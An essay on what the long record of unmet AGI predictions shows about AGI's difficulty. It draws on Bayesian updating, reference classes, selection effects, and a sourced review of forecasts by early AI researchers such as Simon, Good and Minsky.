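# What Unfulfilled Research Programmes Tell Us About the Difficulty of AGI

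## What failure so far can and cannot show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. Researchers have pursued it, and repeatedly promised it, since a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of artificial intelligence. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Other pioneers made similar forecasts during the 1960s. The predicted dates passed without AGI, and funders lost patience in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s. The slumps that followed became known as AI winters. At the workshop's fiftieth anniversary, John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", said that AI "was harder than we thought".

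Many people conclude from this record that AGI is probably very hard and probably far away. A large and able field has worked towards it for seventy years, has repeatedly believed it was close, and has never delivered on time. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) tells the history in this spirit in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. She blames the cycle of promise and disappointment partly on how little anyone understands intelligence, and expects the cycle to continue.

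The search for AGI is a research programme, meaning a sustained effort by a field or organisation towards a stated goal. A programme is unfulfilled if nobody has reached its goal, or if nobody reached it by the promised date. These two kinds of failure are easy to confuse. Simon's missed date is evidence about how reliable he was as a forecaster, and about how far to trust the next confident forecast. It shows that AGI did not arrive by 1980, but it does not rule out any later year. The seventy years of work without reaching the goal are separate and more direct evidence about how difficult AGI is.

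Some people now say that AGI has already arrived, which would refute the argument from failure. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported the company's suggestion that its September 2026 model might mark the arrival of AGI. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman ("I do think we're there"), and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Definitions differ. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) asks for the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, with no condition on cost. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that AGI came with the first large language models. "Virtually any cognitive task" is a more demanding standard, and Astra does not seem to meet it, since by OpenAI's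 own figures the model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, two tests of practical work.

### The textbook committee

The argument from failure is a type of forecast that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman illustrated with a story about himself. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a high-school curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. According to his *Beware the 'inside view'*, the team met every Friday for about a year, outlined the syllabus and wrote a couple of chapters. Kahneman then asked everyone to privately write down how long it would take to finish a draft. The answers clustered around two years.

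Kahneman asked one member, Seymour Fox, an expert on curriculum development, how other teams had fared after reaching the same stage. Fox's own written guess had been as hopeful as the rest, but he now recalled that about 40% of those teams had never finished, and that the others had all taken seven to ten years. He rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later, but the ministry never used it.

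The two-year guesses were an inside view, which is a forecast based on the details of the case, here the chapters written, the chapters left and the pace so far. Fox's answer gave the team an outside view, which is a forecast based on the record of similar cases, without a model of how this one will unfold. The similar cases are the reference class, and the base rate is how often, or how fast, they succeed. In this reference class, 40% failed and the rest took seven to ten years.

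Comparing AI researchers to the committee and their critics to Fox calls for caution. Kahneman calls the close match between Fox's figures and the outcome a fluke, and he claims only that an outside view will show roughly where the answer lies "if the reference class is properly chosen". Fox drew his figures from memory of the teams he happened to know, so they may reflect selection effects. The figures also differ between accounts. In another account, quoted in the LessWrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, the expert's statistics imply "an even chance of failure".

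AGI is harder to forecast from past cases than the textbook was. Fox knew of several committees that had attempted a similar job, and more than half of them had finished it. No earlier field had tried to build a general intelligence. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, counts machine superintelligence among the one-off problems that may have no good reference class, so we don't know even the order of magnitude of their difficulty. A critic can look for looser analogies in other sciences and technologies, or can use AI's own past. The argument from seventy years of failure uses AI's own past, so it depends on what those years were like.

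### Four readings of an unreached goal

A field may work for decades without reaching its goal because the goal is impossible, because it is possible but hard, because the field lacked something the goal requires, such as enough computing power, or because people stopped trying. Failure alone is consistent with all four explanations, which lead to very different forecasts.

The most drastic reading of the failure to build AGI so far is that AGI is impossible. Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a forecast for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave this possibility an initial weight of 10 to 20%. The best-known impossibility results in AI, however, concern particular methods. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that perceptrons, an early and simple kind of neural network, could solve only a narrow range of problems. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026)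 argues that the disappointments of that period and of the 1980s were in part consistent with formal limits of this sort, and not merely due to poor execution. It distinguishes between limits on what a system can represent, what it can learn from a finite sample, and what it can learn with a feasible amount of computation. One method may fail on any of these counts while another succeeds. Networks with many layers, for example, later did much that perceptrons could not.

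Cotton-Barratt offers a simple model of hard problems. Every problem has a difficulty *D*, the amount of resources needed to solve it, and nobody knows *D* beforehand. If a field has used *z* resources without success, it has learned that *D* is greater than *z*. The failure alone does not show whether *D* is twice *z* or a thousand times *z*.

Real researchers also have to choose what to try. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models a solver who can work on existing approaches or spend effort thinking up new ones, some of which will never work. When an approach fails, the solver cannot tell whether the approach was bad or the problem was hard. Wu gives AGI as an example, since a computer scientist may not know which architecture to use or at what scale general intelligence would appear. As a result, the best strategy sometimes involves returning to abandoned approaches,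 which it never would if the solver knew the difficulty from the start.

AI researchers did return to an abandoned approach, neural networks, which were neglected until around 2010 and then took over the field. Mitchell attributes this mostly to the arrival of huge datasets from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods, which let old ideas scale up. Davidson estimates that computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable around 2000. If AGI needs that much computation, researchers in 1965 could not have built it however easy it was in other respects, and their failure is weak evidence about how long it takes once the computers exist.

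There is also good evidence that work on AGI was interrupted. Britain and the United States both cut AI funding sharply after critical government reviews in the 1970s. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, advisers told her to keep "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. Ben Goertzel, an early advocate of AGI research, told Musser that in the 1990s anyone who talked of building real thinking machines risked being taken for "a nutcase". Machine-learning researchers at the time mostly worked on specific tasks. "Seventy years of trying" therefore overstates the effort, because the field often had another goal or very little money.

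More than one of these readings may be true. AGI might be hard, and research on it might also have lacked computing power for its first half-century and lost some years to the AI winters.

### How failed years change belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a failure should make. For a hypothesis *H*,

P(*H* | failure) = P(failure | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(failure).

Belief in a hypothesis grows in proportion to its likelihood, P(failure | *H*), which is how probable the failure would be if the hypothesis were true.

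*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) applies the rule to a lost letter. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in a desk, and it is equally likely to be in any of the desk's eight drawers. In a hundred such searches, we would expect the letter to be in each drawer ten times and outside the desk twenty times. If the first four drawers are empty, forty of those cases are ruled out. The letter is in the desk in forty of the remaining sixty, so the chance that it is in the desk has fallen from 80% to 67%. But the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%. Falk and colleagues gave versions of the problem to 61 students, and none gave the right probabilities for the desk.

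Whether a failure should raise or lower hope for the next attempt depends on whether it rules out a possibility. Suppose someone is searching a chest of drawers for an object that may not be there. If she checks each drawer only once, every empty drawer makes the next one more likely to hold the object, even though the object is less likely to be there at all. If she forgets which drawers she has opened and may reopen them, both chances fall. AI research probably lies somewhere between these cases, since it eliminates some bad ideas but may also reject a good one after a poor attempt, as the history of neural networks suggests. The usual simplification is to assume the forgetful case, in which each year has the same unknown chance of success.

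Take two hypotheses about AGI of that kind. On one, the annual chance of success, meaning the probability that a goal still unreached falls in the next year, is 1/50. On the other it is 1/500. Someone who starts by believing each equally then observes 70 failed years, from 1956 to 2026. The likelihoods are

(49/50)^70 ≈ 0.24 and (499/500)^70 ≈ 0.87.

Belief in the harder hypothesis becomes 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.24), or about 78%.

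The pessimists are right that failure is evidence of difficulty. It is very strong evidence against the most hopeful views. If the chance of success were 1/10 each year, 70 straight years of failure would happen less than once in a thousand times. But the same failures move even odds between the two hypotheses only to about 78 to 22 in favour of the more pessimistic one. The chance of AGI within the next twenty years, averaged over the two, falls from 19% to 10%. That is a large drop, but a forecaster could hardly ignore a 10% chance.

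Failure so far is much weaker evidence about whether AGI is hard or extremely hard. Using a similar model in *Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) found that 56 years without AI counted heavily against imminent success but hardly changed the relative odds of a 200-year wait and a two-million-year wait. Failure also does little to distinguish extremely hard from impossible. Seventy years of failure would be certain if AGI were impossible, but they would also have a probability of 0.87 if the chance of success were 1/500 each year. If someone initially gives impossibility a 10% probability and divides the rest equally between yearly chances of 1/50 and 1/500, the 70 years of failure raise the probability of impossibility to about 17%.

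### Which years count as attempts

If computers have been powerful enough to make AGI achievable only for the last 16 years, since about 2010, the likelihoods become 0.72 and 0.97, and belief in the harder hypothesis rises only to about 57%. The table also includes a start date of 2000, Davidson's date for when brain-scale computing became affordable.

| Failed years counted | Likelihood at 1/50 a year | Likelihood at 1/500 a year | Belief in 1/500 | Chance of AGI in the next 20 years |
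|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 50% | 19% |
| 16 (from 2010) | 0.72 | 0.97 | 57% | 16% |
| 26 (from 2000) | 0.59 | 0.95 | 62% | 15% |
| 70 (from 1956) | 0.24 | 0.87 | 78% | 10% |

The difference arises because a failed year shifts belief only if the hypotheses assign different probabilities to failure. With adequate computers, a year fails with probability 0.98 on the easier hypothesis and 0.998 on the harder one, so each failure multiplies the odds in favour of the harder hypothesis by about 1.018. Seventy such years multiply the odds by 3.6, and sixteen by only 1.3. In a year when the computers were too weak, failure was certain on either hypothesis, so the odds do not change. If computers were adequate in only 16 of the 70 years, the other 54 do not affect the odds, however much useful science people did in them.

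The starting date is a matter of judgement and open to abuse. An optimist can choose the latest breakthrough, while a pessimist can go back to the first digital computer in 1945, or to around 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. Davidson tried several dates in his own model, looking ahead from the end of 2020. For someone who initially put the annual chance of AGI at 1/100, the probability of AGI by 2036 was 12% with a start in 2000, 8.9% with 1956, 8.4% with 1945 and 3.3% with 1650. For someone who began at 1/1000, it was 1.5% with any of the three later dates and 1.2% with 1650. The choice matters most to people who were hopeful at the start, because anyone who expected to wait many centuries learns little from a few failed decades. Davidson concluded that the failure to date is "not strong evidence" for a low chance of AGI by 2036.

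Counting calendar years also treats every year as an equal attempt, although a large industry now makes more attempts in a year than a handful of people with slow machines once did. And it ignores partial progress, so 2026 counts as much as 1976. Davidson deliberately leaves out evidence about how close AGI is, and accepts that some people will think it the most important evidence. In 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

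## How selection shapes the programmes we remember

AI's own record is hard to interpret, so people who want to know how difficult AGI is often turn to other research programmes. Pessimists mention nuclear fusion or the search for a cure for cancer, while optimists mention the Moon landing or the Wright brothers. These cases come to mind because they are unfinished or famous, or because they make a good story, so they are not a random sample of all research programmes. The resulting distortion is called a selection effect. Some selection effects make AGI look harder than the full record would, and others make it look easier.

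### Why unfinished goals are mostly hard ones

Suppose a field sets ten goals every year. Nine are easy and take 5 years each, and one is hard and takes 100 years. After a century, the field reaches as many goals each year as it sets. From then on, it always has 45 easy goals open, nine from each of the last five years, and 100 hard ones. Hard goals therefore make up 69% of the open goals, even though they are 10% of the goals the field sets.

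Statisticians call this length-biased sampling, in which long-lasting items are over-represented among those open at any one moment. *Uniform convergence of the empirical cumulative distribution function under informative selection* (2012) traces a classic example to David Cox, who considered samples of textile fibres in which longer fibres are more likely to be picked. Similarly, *The screening mammography paradox* explains that screening is more likely to find slow-growing breast tumours, because they spend longer at a stage where a scan can detect them before symptoms appear. Anyone who studied only the tumours found by screening would underestimate how fast breast cancer grows.

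The size of the bias depends on how much the durations vary. *Estimating duration in sex work from cross-sectional studies*, which deals with the same problem in surveys of people currently in an occupation, gives the formula

mean duration of open items = mean duration of all items × (1 + CV²),

where CV is the standard deviation of the durations divided by their mean. In the example, the average goal takes 14.5 years and CV² is about 3.86, so the average open goal takes about 70.5 years. Someone who judged the difficulty of ambitious research from well-known unfinished programmes would overestimate the typical wait almost fivefold.

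This bias makes forecasts too pessimistic when they use other open goals as the reference class, but it does not show that AGI is easy. If we knew only that a goal was open, the right probability that it was hard would be 69%, and in this example any goal open for more than five years is certainly hard. But a forecast updated on seventy years without AGI already accounts for AGI still being open. Lowering that forecast again because open goals are usually hard would count the same evidence twice.

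AI is also too young to have reached a steady state. The table shows how the example would look in a field that began 70 years ago.

| | Easy goals | Hard goals | Hard goals as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set each year | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| Open in the steady state | 45 | 100 | 69% |
| Open after 70 years | 45 | 70 | 61% |
| Reached after 70 years | 585 | 0 | 0% |

In the younger field, the finished goals are as misleading as the open ones, but in the opposite direction. All 585 took five years, because there has not been time to finish any hard goals. Someone who studied only them would conclude that research takes five years, which is about a third of the true average.

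### Triumphs and missing failures

Lists of great technological achievements usually leave out failed attempts. Almost all of them include the Apollo programme. In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade, and NASA did it in July 1969. Many people concluded that enough money and determination could solve any well-defined technical problem.

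Campaigners for cancer research drew that conclusion almost at once. In December 1969 they told President Nixon in a newspaper advertisement that he could cure cancer, and proposed a target of 1976, the country's 200th birthday. In his 1971 State of the Union address Nixon called for the kind of concentrated effort that had split the atom and taken man to the Moon, and in December he signed the National Cancer Act. This "war on cancer" has achieved a lot. The US death rate from cancer has fallen by about a third since its peak in 1991, and doctors now cure most children with leukaemia. But cancer still kills around 600,000 Americans a year, and there is still no general cure of the kind the campaigners hoped for by 1976.

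Apollo and the war on cancer had similar political support but different starting points. Apollo's engineers already knew the physics of getting to the Moon, although they had much left to design and build. When the war on cancer began in 1971, nobody had yet identified a human gene that causes cancer, and cancer turned out to be many diseases. An observer in 1969 who knew only of Apollo and the wartime atomic bomb project would have counted two successes in two attempts and been too confident about curing cancer.

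The effect of forgotten failures is easy to calculate if we know how often people forget them:

odds of success among remembered programmes = true odds × (chance of remembering a success / chance of remembering a failure).

If one programme in four succeeds, and people are ten times as likely to remember a success as a failure, they will remember ten successes for every three failures. The success rate will then appear to be 77% instead of 25%. Nobody has measured this difference in recall for large research programmes, so any correction involves guesswork. Davidson, for example, uses a threefold correction for missing failures.

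Successes also look more certain afterwards than they did at the time. Wayne Hale (2008), a NASA manager, wrote that "in retrospect, history looks deterministic", but that the Wright brothers' invention might not have happened if any of a thousand events had gone differently. Both effects push forecasts towards optimism. Spectacular failures are a partial exception because people remember them. The war on cancer is famous enough to appear in arguments like this one, but a programme that its funders quietly closed after six years probably isn't.

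### Solved problems that stop being called AI

AI has a selection effect of its own, because people tend to stop calling a problem "AI" once a machine can solve it. A popular saying, known as Tesler's theorem, defines AI as whatever hasn't been done yet. Researchers used to consider reading printed text and recognising speech central problems of AI, but most people thought of the software as ordinary engineering once it worked reliably. The historian Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorb AI's successes and AI researchers are left with the problems they haven't solved.

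On that definition AI could never succeed. Anyone who judges the field by what is called AI will therefore underestimate its record and be too pessimistic. Fixing the list of tasks beforehand avoids this bias. Chess and speech recognition are cognitive tasks, so they count towards "virtually any cognitive task" whatever people call the programs that do them. The bias may be weaker than it used to be, because companies now have commercial reasons to call ordinary software AI.

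However, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a good argument in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) that the changing label partly reflects which tasks machines master first. Because people are unsure how much intelligence each task needs, the first impressive tasks that machines perform will tend to be those "where we were most wrong about how much effort was required". Before 1997, some people thought a computer would need near-general intelligence to beat the world chess champion. That year, IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov with methods that were of little use for anything else. According to Yudkowsky, this mostly showed that chess was easier than people had thought.

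So counting solved tasks can make AGI look closer than it is, even though leaving them out makes it look further away. A success should count for more when the method behind it is more general. Yudkowsky took the Go program AlphaGo more seriously than the chess program Deep Blue because AlphaGo's designers had applied fairly general learning techniques to one game. By the same reasoning, a single model that can translate, write software and prove theorems is better evidence of progress towards AGI than three separate programs that each do one of these things.

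### Who makes forecasts and who keeps their funding

Someone who expects AGI within fifteen years has a better reason to spend a career on it than someone who expects it in a hundred and fifty. As a result, AI researchers are likely to be more optimistic than equally well-informed people who chose another career. Suppose a goal is 50 years away, and the guesses of everyone who might work on it are spread evenly between 10 and 90 years. If only those who expect success within 30 years join the field, their forecasts will all be too early, by an average of 30 years, even though the whole group's average guess was correct.

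This should make us more cautious about the dates AI researchers give now, which are likely to be too early. It also makes their past errors weaker evidence that AGI is unusually difficult, since a field full of optimists would miss its dates even if the goal were only moderately hard. Forecasters who treat each missed date as new evidence of difficulty will therefore be too pessimistic.

Journalists then choose which forecasts the public hears, and they prefer bold ones. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collects forty years of public statements about atomic energy. In January 1933, Karl Compton, the president of MIT, declined to dismiss the new particle accelerators, and a newspaper ran the headline "Science Now Ready to Harness Vast Force". In December 1934, a reporter got the opposite view from Albert Einstein, under the headline "Atom Energy Hope is Spiked by Einstein".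 That same year, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau gave a much better answer. He said atomic energy looked like science fiction if it relied on charged particles, but would work if someone found a reaction that neutrons could start and that released more neutrons. A conditional forecast like Landau's is harder to turn into a headline or an anecdote.

Funding also affects which programmes we see. If funders tend to close programmes that look hopeless, then a programme that has survived for decades is more likely to be promising than its lack of success alone would suggest. For example, if funders reviewed every programme once a decade, and each time renewed 90% of the promising ones and 60% of the hopeless ones, surviving three reviews would multiply the odds that a programme is promising by (0.9/0.6)³, or about 3.4. Forecasters who ignore this will be too pessimistic about old programmes that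 still have funding.

Survival is weaker evidence of promise for AGI than for programmes with smaller potential rewards, because funders consider the size of the reward as well as the chance of success. Alchemists found patrons for centuries because even a small chance of making gold seemed worth paying for. AI lost much of its funding twice and recovered both times, and investors today may be paying as much for useful products developed along the way as for AGI itself.

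People also give up on good ideas. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934 but could not find an element that would sustain one. Badash and colleagues report that in the last days of 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty asking it to withdraw the patent. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, had just found the first evidence of uranium fission, and a month later Szilard cabled London to disregard his letter.

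### Experts who said "impossible" too soon

Optimists about AGI have their own favourite anecdotes, in which an expert dismisses a technology shortly before it arrives. The philosopher Toby Ord uses three of them in *The Precipice* (2020), and Yudkowsky used the same three earlier. Ernest Rutherford called atomic energy "moonshine" in 1933, and Szilard thought of the chain reaction the next morning. Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" in 1939, and he had built the first reactor by the end of 1942. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew in 1903.

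Ord concludes that when eminent scientists confidently dismiss a technology, we may reasonably doubt that it will arrive, but we should not stake our lives on their being right. Yudkowsky goes further and argues that five years before an important technology appears, it very often still seems decades away, even to the people building it. Michael Aird, in *Failures in technology forecasting* (2020), agrees with much of this but doubts that the three cases are good evidence for it.

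Rutherford's forecast was more careful than the anecdote suggests. In the version that Badash and colleagues quote, he was describing what was possible "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". Physicists at the time fired protons at atoms, and only about one proton in a hundred million caused a reaction, so the machines used far more energy than the reactions released. According to Europhysics News (2011), his remark was true of single reactions, and it took a chain reaction to change the situation. In 1936 Rutherford said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could produce them using little energy. He may also have been more worried than he admitted, since around 1930 he had told a senior British defence official that nuclear research might one day matter to the country's defence.

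Rutherford was still wrong if he meant that atomic energy was not worth thinking about. The essay *Technology Forecasting* describes the general mistake, which is to show that one route to a technology will fail when only one route needs to succeed. But the story exaggerates how quickly he was proved wrong. Historians disagree about exactly when Szilard had his idea, and Szilard then spent five years without finding a suitable element. He had the idea partly because Rutherford's remark annoyed him, and Aird thought this link made the error less surprising. A commenter on Aird's post replied that a forecast that helps to bring about its own failure is an excellent example of unpredictability, and Aird partly accepted the point.

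Whether Fermi was wrong depends on what he meant by "remote possibility". When asked, he said ten percent, and the physicist Isidor Rabi objected that ten percent is not remote if it means that people may die. Aird points out that Fermi may have been a good forecaster, since ten-percent events should happen one time in ten. We would need many more of his predictions to find out. Another commenter answered that Fermi's estimate still shows how little even a leading expert could know four years before the first reactor. That seems right, and it supports wide uncertainty about new technologies, but not the stronger claim that experts are usually too pessimistic. Yudkowsky also recalls Fermi saying in 1940 that useful nuclear power would be fifty years off, but admits that he has no citation.

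The evidence for Wilbur Wright's remark is weaker still. It comes from a speech he gave in 1908, seven years after the remark, when he had an obvious reason to tell a good story. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission gives two other versions, in which Wilbur said men would not fly "within our lifetime" or, as Orville remembered it, "within a thousand years". Time magazine repeats the thousand-year version as a prediction. In every version he was speaking after a disappointing season of glider tests, so he may have been expressing frustration more than making a forecast.

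Wright's letters give a different impression. Smithsonian Education's *Research and Experiment* reproduces one from September 1900 in which he told his father, "It is my belief that flight is possible". In January 1908 he maintained in a letter to the engineer Octave Chanute that rivals would need at least five years to solve the problem independently. He also noted that two years had passed since three rivals predicted that someone in France would surpass the Wrights' feats within three months. Neither forecast is nearly as famous as the fifty-year one. The evidence that other people were pessimistic about flight is better. The FAA's *A Legacy of Greatness* quotes the Washington Post as saying in 1897, "It is a fact that man can't fly."

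Even if all three stories were accurate, they would show only that experts sometimes make this mistake. To judge how much weight a denial deserves, we need to compare how often experts say "not for fifty years" when a technology is close with how often they say it when the technology is far away. The anecdotes include only cases where it was close. Yudkowsky acknowledges that people also said "fifty years" when it was true, but argues that the two situations feel the same to the person making the forecast. That may be so, but three chosen cases cannot show how often experts make the mistake. Aird argues that someone looking for bad forecasts could probably find a handful this striking whether experts were right 99% of the time or 1% of the time.

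The selection matters less if the cases come from a small group, as Daniel Kokotajlo argued in the comments on Aird's post. If there have been only about a hundred technologies as important as aeroplanes and nuclear weapons, and those two surprised almost everyone, then at least 2% of them did. This minimum holds only if both surprises were real and the list of a hundred is fair. Kokotajlo suggested checking a less selective sample, a set of sudden technological advances that the research group AI Impacts had chosen because they broke earlier trends, to see how many had surprised experts at the time.

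## The early promises of AI and the record of dated predictions

AI's best-known forecasts were too optimistic, the opposite of Rutherford's error. Between 1956 and 1973, several founders of the field predicted that machines would match human intelligence within a few decades, and critics still quote them as proof that AI researchers cannot judge how hard their goal is. Some of these quotations are fair, but others are missing important context, and the most extreme one may be invented.

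### Four predictions for 1967

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a banquet address to American operations researchers in Pittsburgh, which he had written with Allen Newell and which they published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Simon, Newell and their colleague J. C. Shaw had built a program that searched for proofs of theorems in logic. Simon told the audience that the world now had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He also predicted, without giving a date, that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does.

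He did put a date on four narrower predictions, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics considered to have real aesthetic value. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs by then.

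None of the four predictions had clearly come true by 1967. Chess took forty years instead of ten. The theorem and music predictions have no definite dates, because the first depends on what counts as an important theorem and how much help the computer may have, and the second depends on which critics one asks.

Psychology moved in Simon's direction, but slowly. Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* reports that even Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, which was sympathetic to his ideas, was running no simulations of thought as late as 1969. Most psychologists accepted the idea that thinking is a kind of computation only after personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s. This was more a change of outlook than a switch to writing theories as programs, but Simon's prediction also allowed for theories in the form of "qualitative statements about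 the characteristics of computer programs". Conversable Economist shortens this phrase to "qualitative statements", and a prediction worded that way could hardly have failed.

Simon judged his own record generously. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) cites a 1994 interview in which he maintained that everything had come true except the chess prediction, which was off by a factor of four. Only the chess prediction had a test that an opponent would have accepted, so it is the best guide to his accuracy. Applying the same factor to the twenty-year forecast he made in 1960 would move its date from 1980 to 2040.

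### What Simon meant by "any work"

In a 1960 paper on whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985, Simon made the famous forecast that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original sources of many early forecasts for Open Philanthropy, thinks people exaggerate Simon's claim. He doubts that Simon was clearly predicting human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon predicted that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that involve rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face service.

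Comparative advantage, however, is compatible with machines that are better than people at everything. In Simon's example, computers are a hundred times faster than executives at making investment decisions, but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances. Firms would then use computers for the investments and leave the grievances to the executives. His remarks on comparative advantage concern the jobs people will have and put no limit on what machines will be able to do.

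Other lines in the paper are harder to read charitably. Langlois quotes Simon as expecting that in "much less than twenty-five years" people would have the technical ability to replace "any and all human functions in organizations". Simon also wrote that it would be surprising if nobody duplicated the brain's problem-solving and information-handling abilities within the next decade, though he thought eyes, hands and legs would take longer. So the familiar quotation fairly represents his views on machine thinking, which were badly wrong.

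The quotation leaves out a correct prediction from Simon's paper, that machines would take over routine, well-defined tasks while people moved into design, management, maintenance and personal service. Langlois thought in 2002 that this prediction had held up remarkably well.

### Good's receding date

The British mathematician I. J. Good made at least four forecasts, which makes him the best example of how one careful optimist changed his mind.

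| Year of forecast | What Good expected | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful" artificial brain | 1979, range 1972 to 1989 |
| 1962 | Machines that design better machines and transform science | 1978 |
| 1965 | A machine far beyond any human intellect | More likely than not by 2000 |
| 1970 | The same | About 1994, give or take ten years |

All four predictions were more cautious than they look in a table. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) guessed twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", assuming that someone succeeded within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) introduced the 1978 date with "for what it is worth" and put the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He then warned that he might be wrong, and that we might have to settle for machines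 that are "merely fantastically useful for information retrieval". Even Muehlhauser, who is careful about context, quotes the date without this warning.

Between 1959 and 1970, Good moved his central date from 1979 to 1994. By his own estimates, such a machine was 20 years away in 1959 and 24 years away in 1970. Forecasters should push their dates back like this after a failure if the failure is evidence of difficulty. Good still didn't push his back far enough, since 2004, the end of his last range, passed without such a machine.

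Good was much better at foreseeing the method. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he expected success to come from a very large artificial neural net. It would learn through positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does, and pick up the meaning of language without its designers having to solve every problem in semantics first. This is a fair sketch of a modern language model, although Good also thought tiny radio transmitters might connect the artificial neurons.

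### Minsky and the Life article

In 1961 Marvin Minsky said, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He lived until 2016, but because he said "may", nothing could have proved him wrong. He was much firmer in 1967, when he wrote that he was convinced few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines "within a generation", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline was 1997 at the latest, and the prediction was clearly false.

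People often prefer to quote a more dramatic prediction from a November 1970 Life magazine article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", which would educate itself to genius level within months. Other researchers supposedly thought this a little optimistic and predicted fifteen years instead.

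Minsky denied having said it, and in a 1997 book he called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser found reports that Minsky also wrote a long rebuttal when the article appeared. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach made other, easily checked errors. He misspelled Shakey's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that the robot could explore the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely get along a straight corridor.

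Minsky's denial is not conclusive. He later said that around 1970 he had shared John McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but the earliest source Muehlhauser could find for Minsky endorsing that view dates from 1981. The safest course is to drop the Life quotation and base the case against Minsky as a forecaster on his 1967 prediction, which is in his own book.

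### What their colleagues expected

Simon, Good and Minsky were unusual among their colleagues. Most early publications on AI contain no prediction of when it would reach human level, though Muehlhauser points out that sceptics may have had less reason to write about the question. The researchers who did write about it were often cautious. In 1960 the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much military thinking by themselves until 1980. He expected people and computers to work as partners before then, for a period that he said might last ten years or five hundred.

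Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had attended the Dartmouth workshop and was at least as eminent as Simon or Minsky. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer in which no single component had an easily described job, a description that fits neural networks well. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

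John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, was not an AI expert and said so. At a 1961 panel, McCarthy told Pierce that his picture of computing was out of date, but Pierce was not persuaded. Minsky then said he doubted that an IBM 704, a computer from the mid-1950s, could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it only had more memory, but he thought it was possible. Pierce asked, "how long do we have to wait?" A 2015 Samsung phone was about 2.9 million times as fast as the 704 but was still not as intelligent as a person.

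The first survey of experts dates from 1972. Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Of those who answered, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said later than that. The 50-year mark passed in 2022. If human level means being able to do virtually any cognitive task, only the last group, which was also the largest, has not been proved wrong.

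AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that Michie's survey seems to have offered no choice between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected to wait 35 years had to choose an answer that was too early or too late. Michie also did not ask how confident people were, and he surveyed them late in the period. By 1972 the US government had stopped paying for machine translation, and research on perceptrons had almost ended. The survey therefore shows that extreme optimism was a minority view by the time the first AI winter began, but it doesn't show what the field believed in 1960, when Simon was writing.

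Few experts gave dates after that. Muehlhauser concludes that the boom of the early 1980s, which included Japan's Fifth Generation project, was mostly about expert systems, programs that captured a specialist's knowledge of one narrow subject. Historians often treat it as a second round of promises about human-level AI. Senior researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of the boom, to warn colleagues against overselling. If Muehlhauser is right, the founders' missed dates come mainly from one period of about fifteen years, and the claim that the field kept promising AGI throughout its history is too strong.

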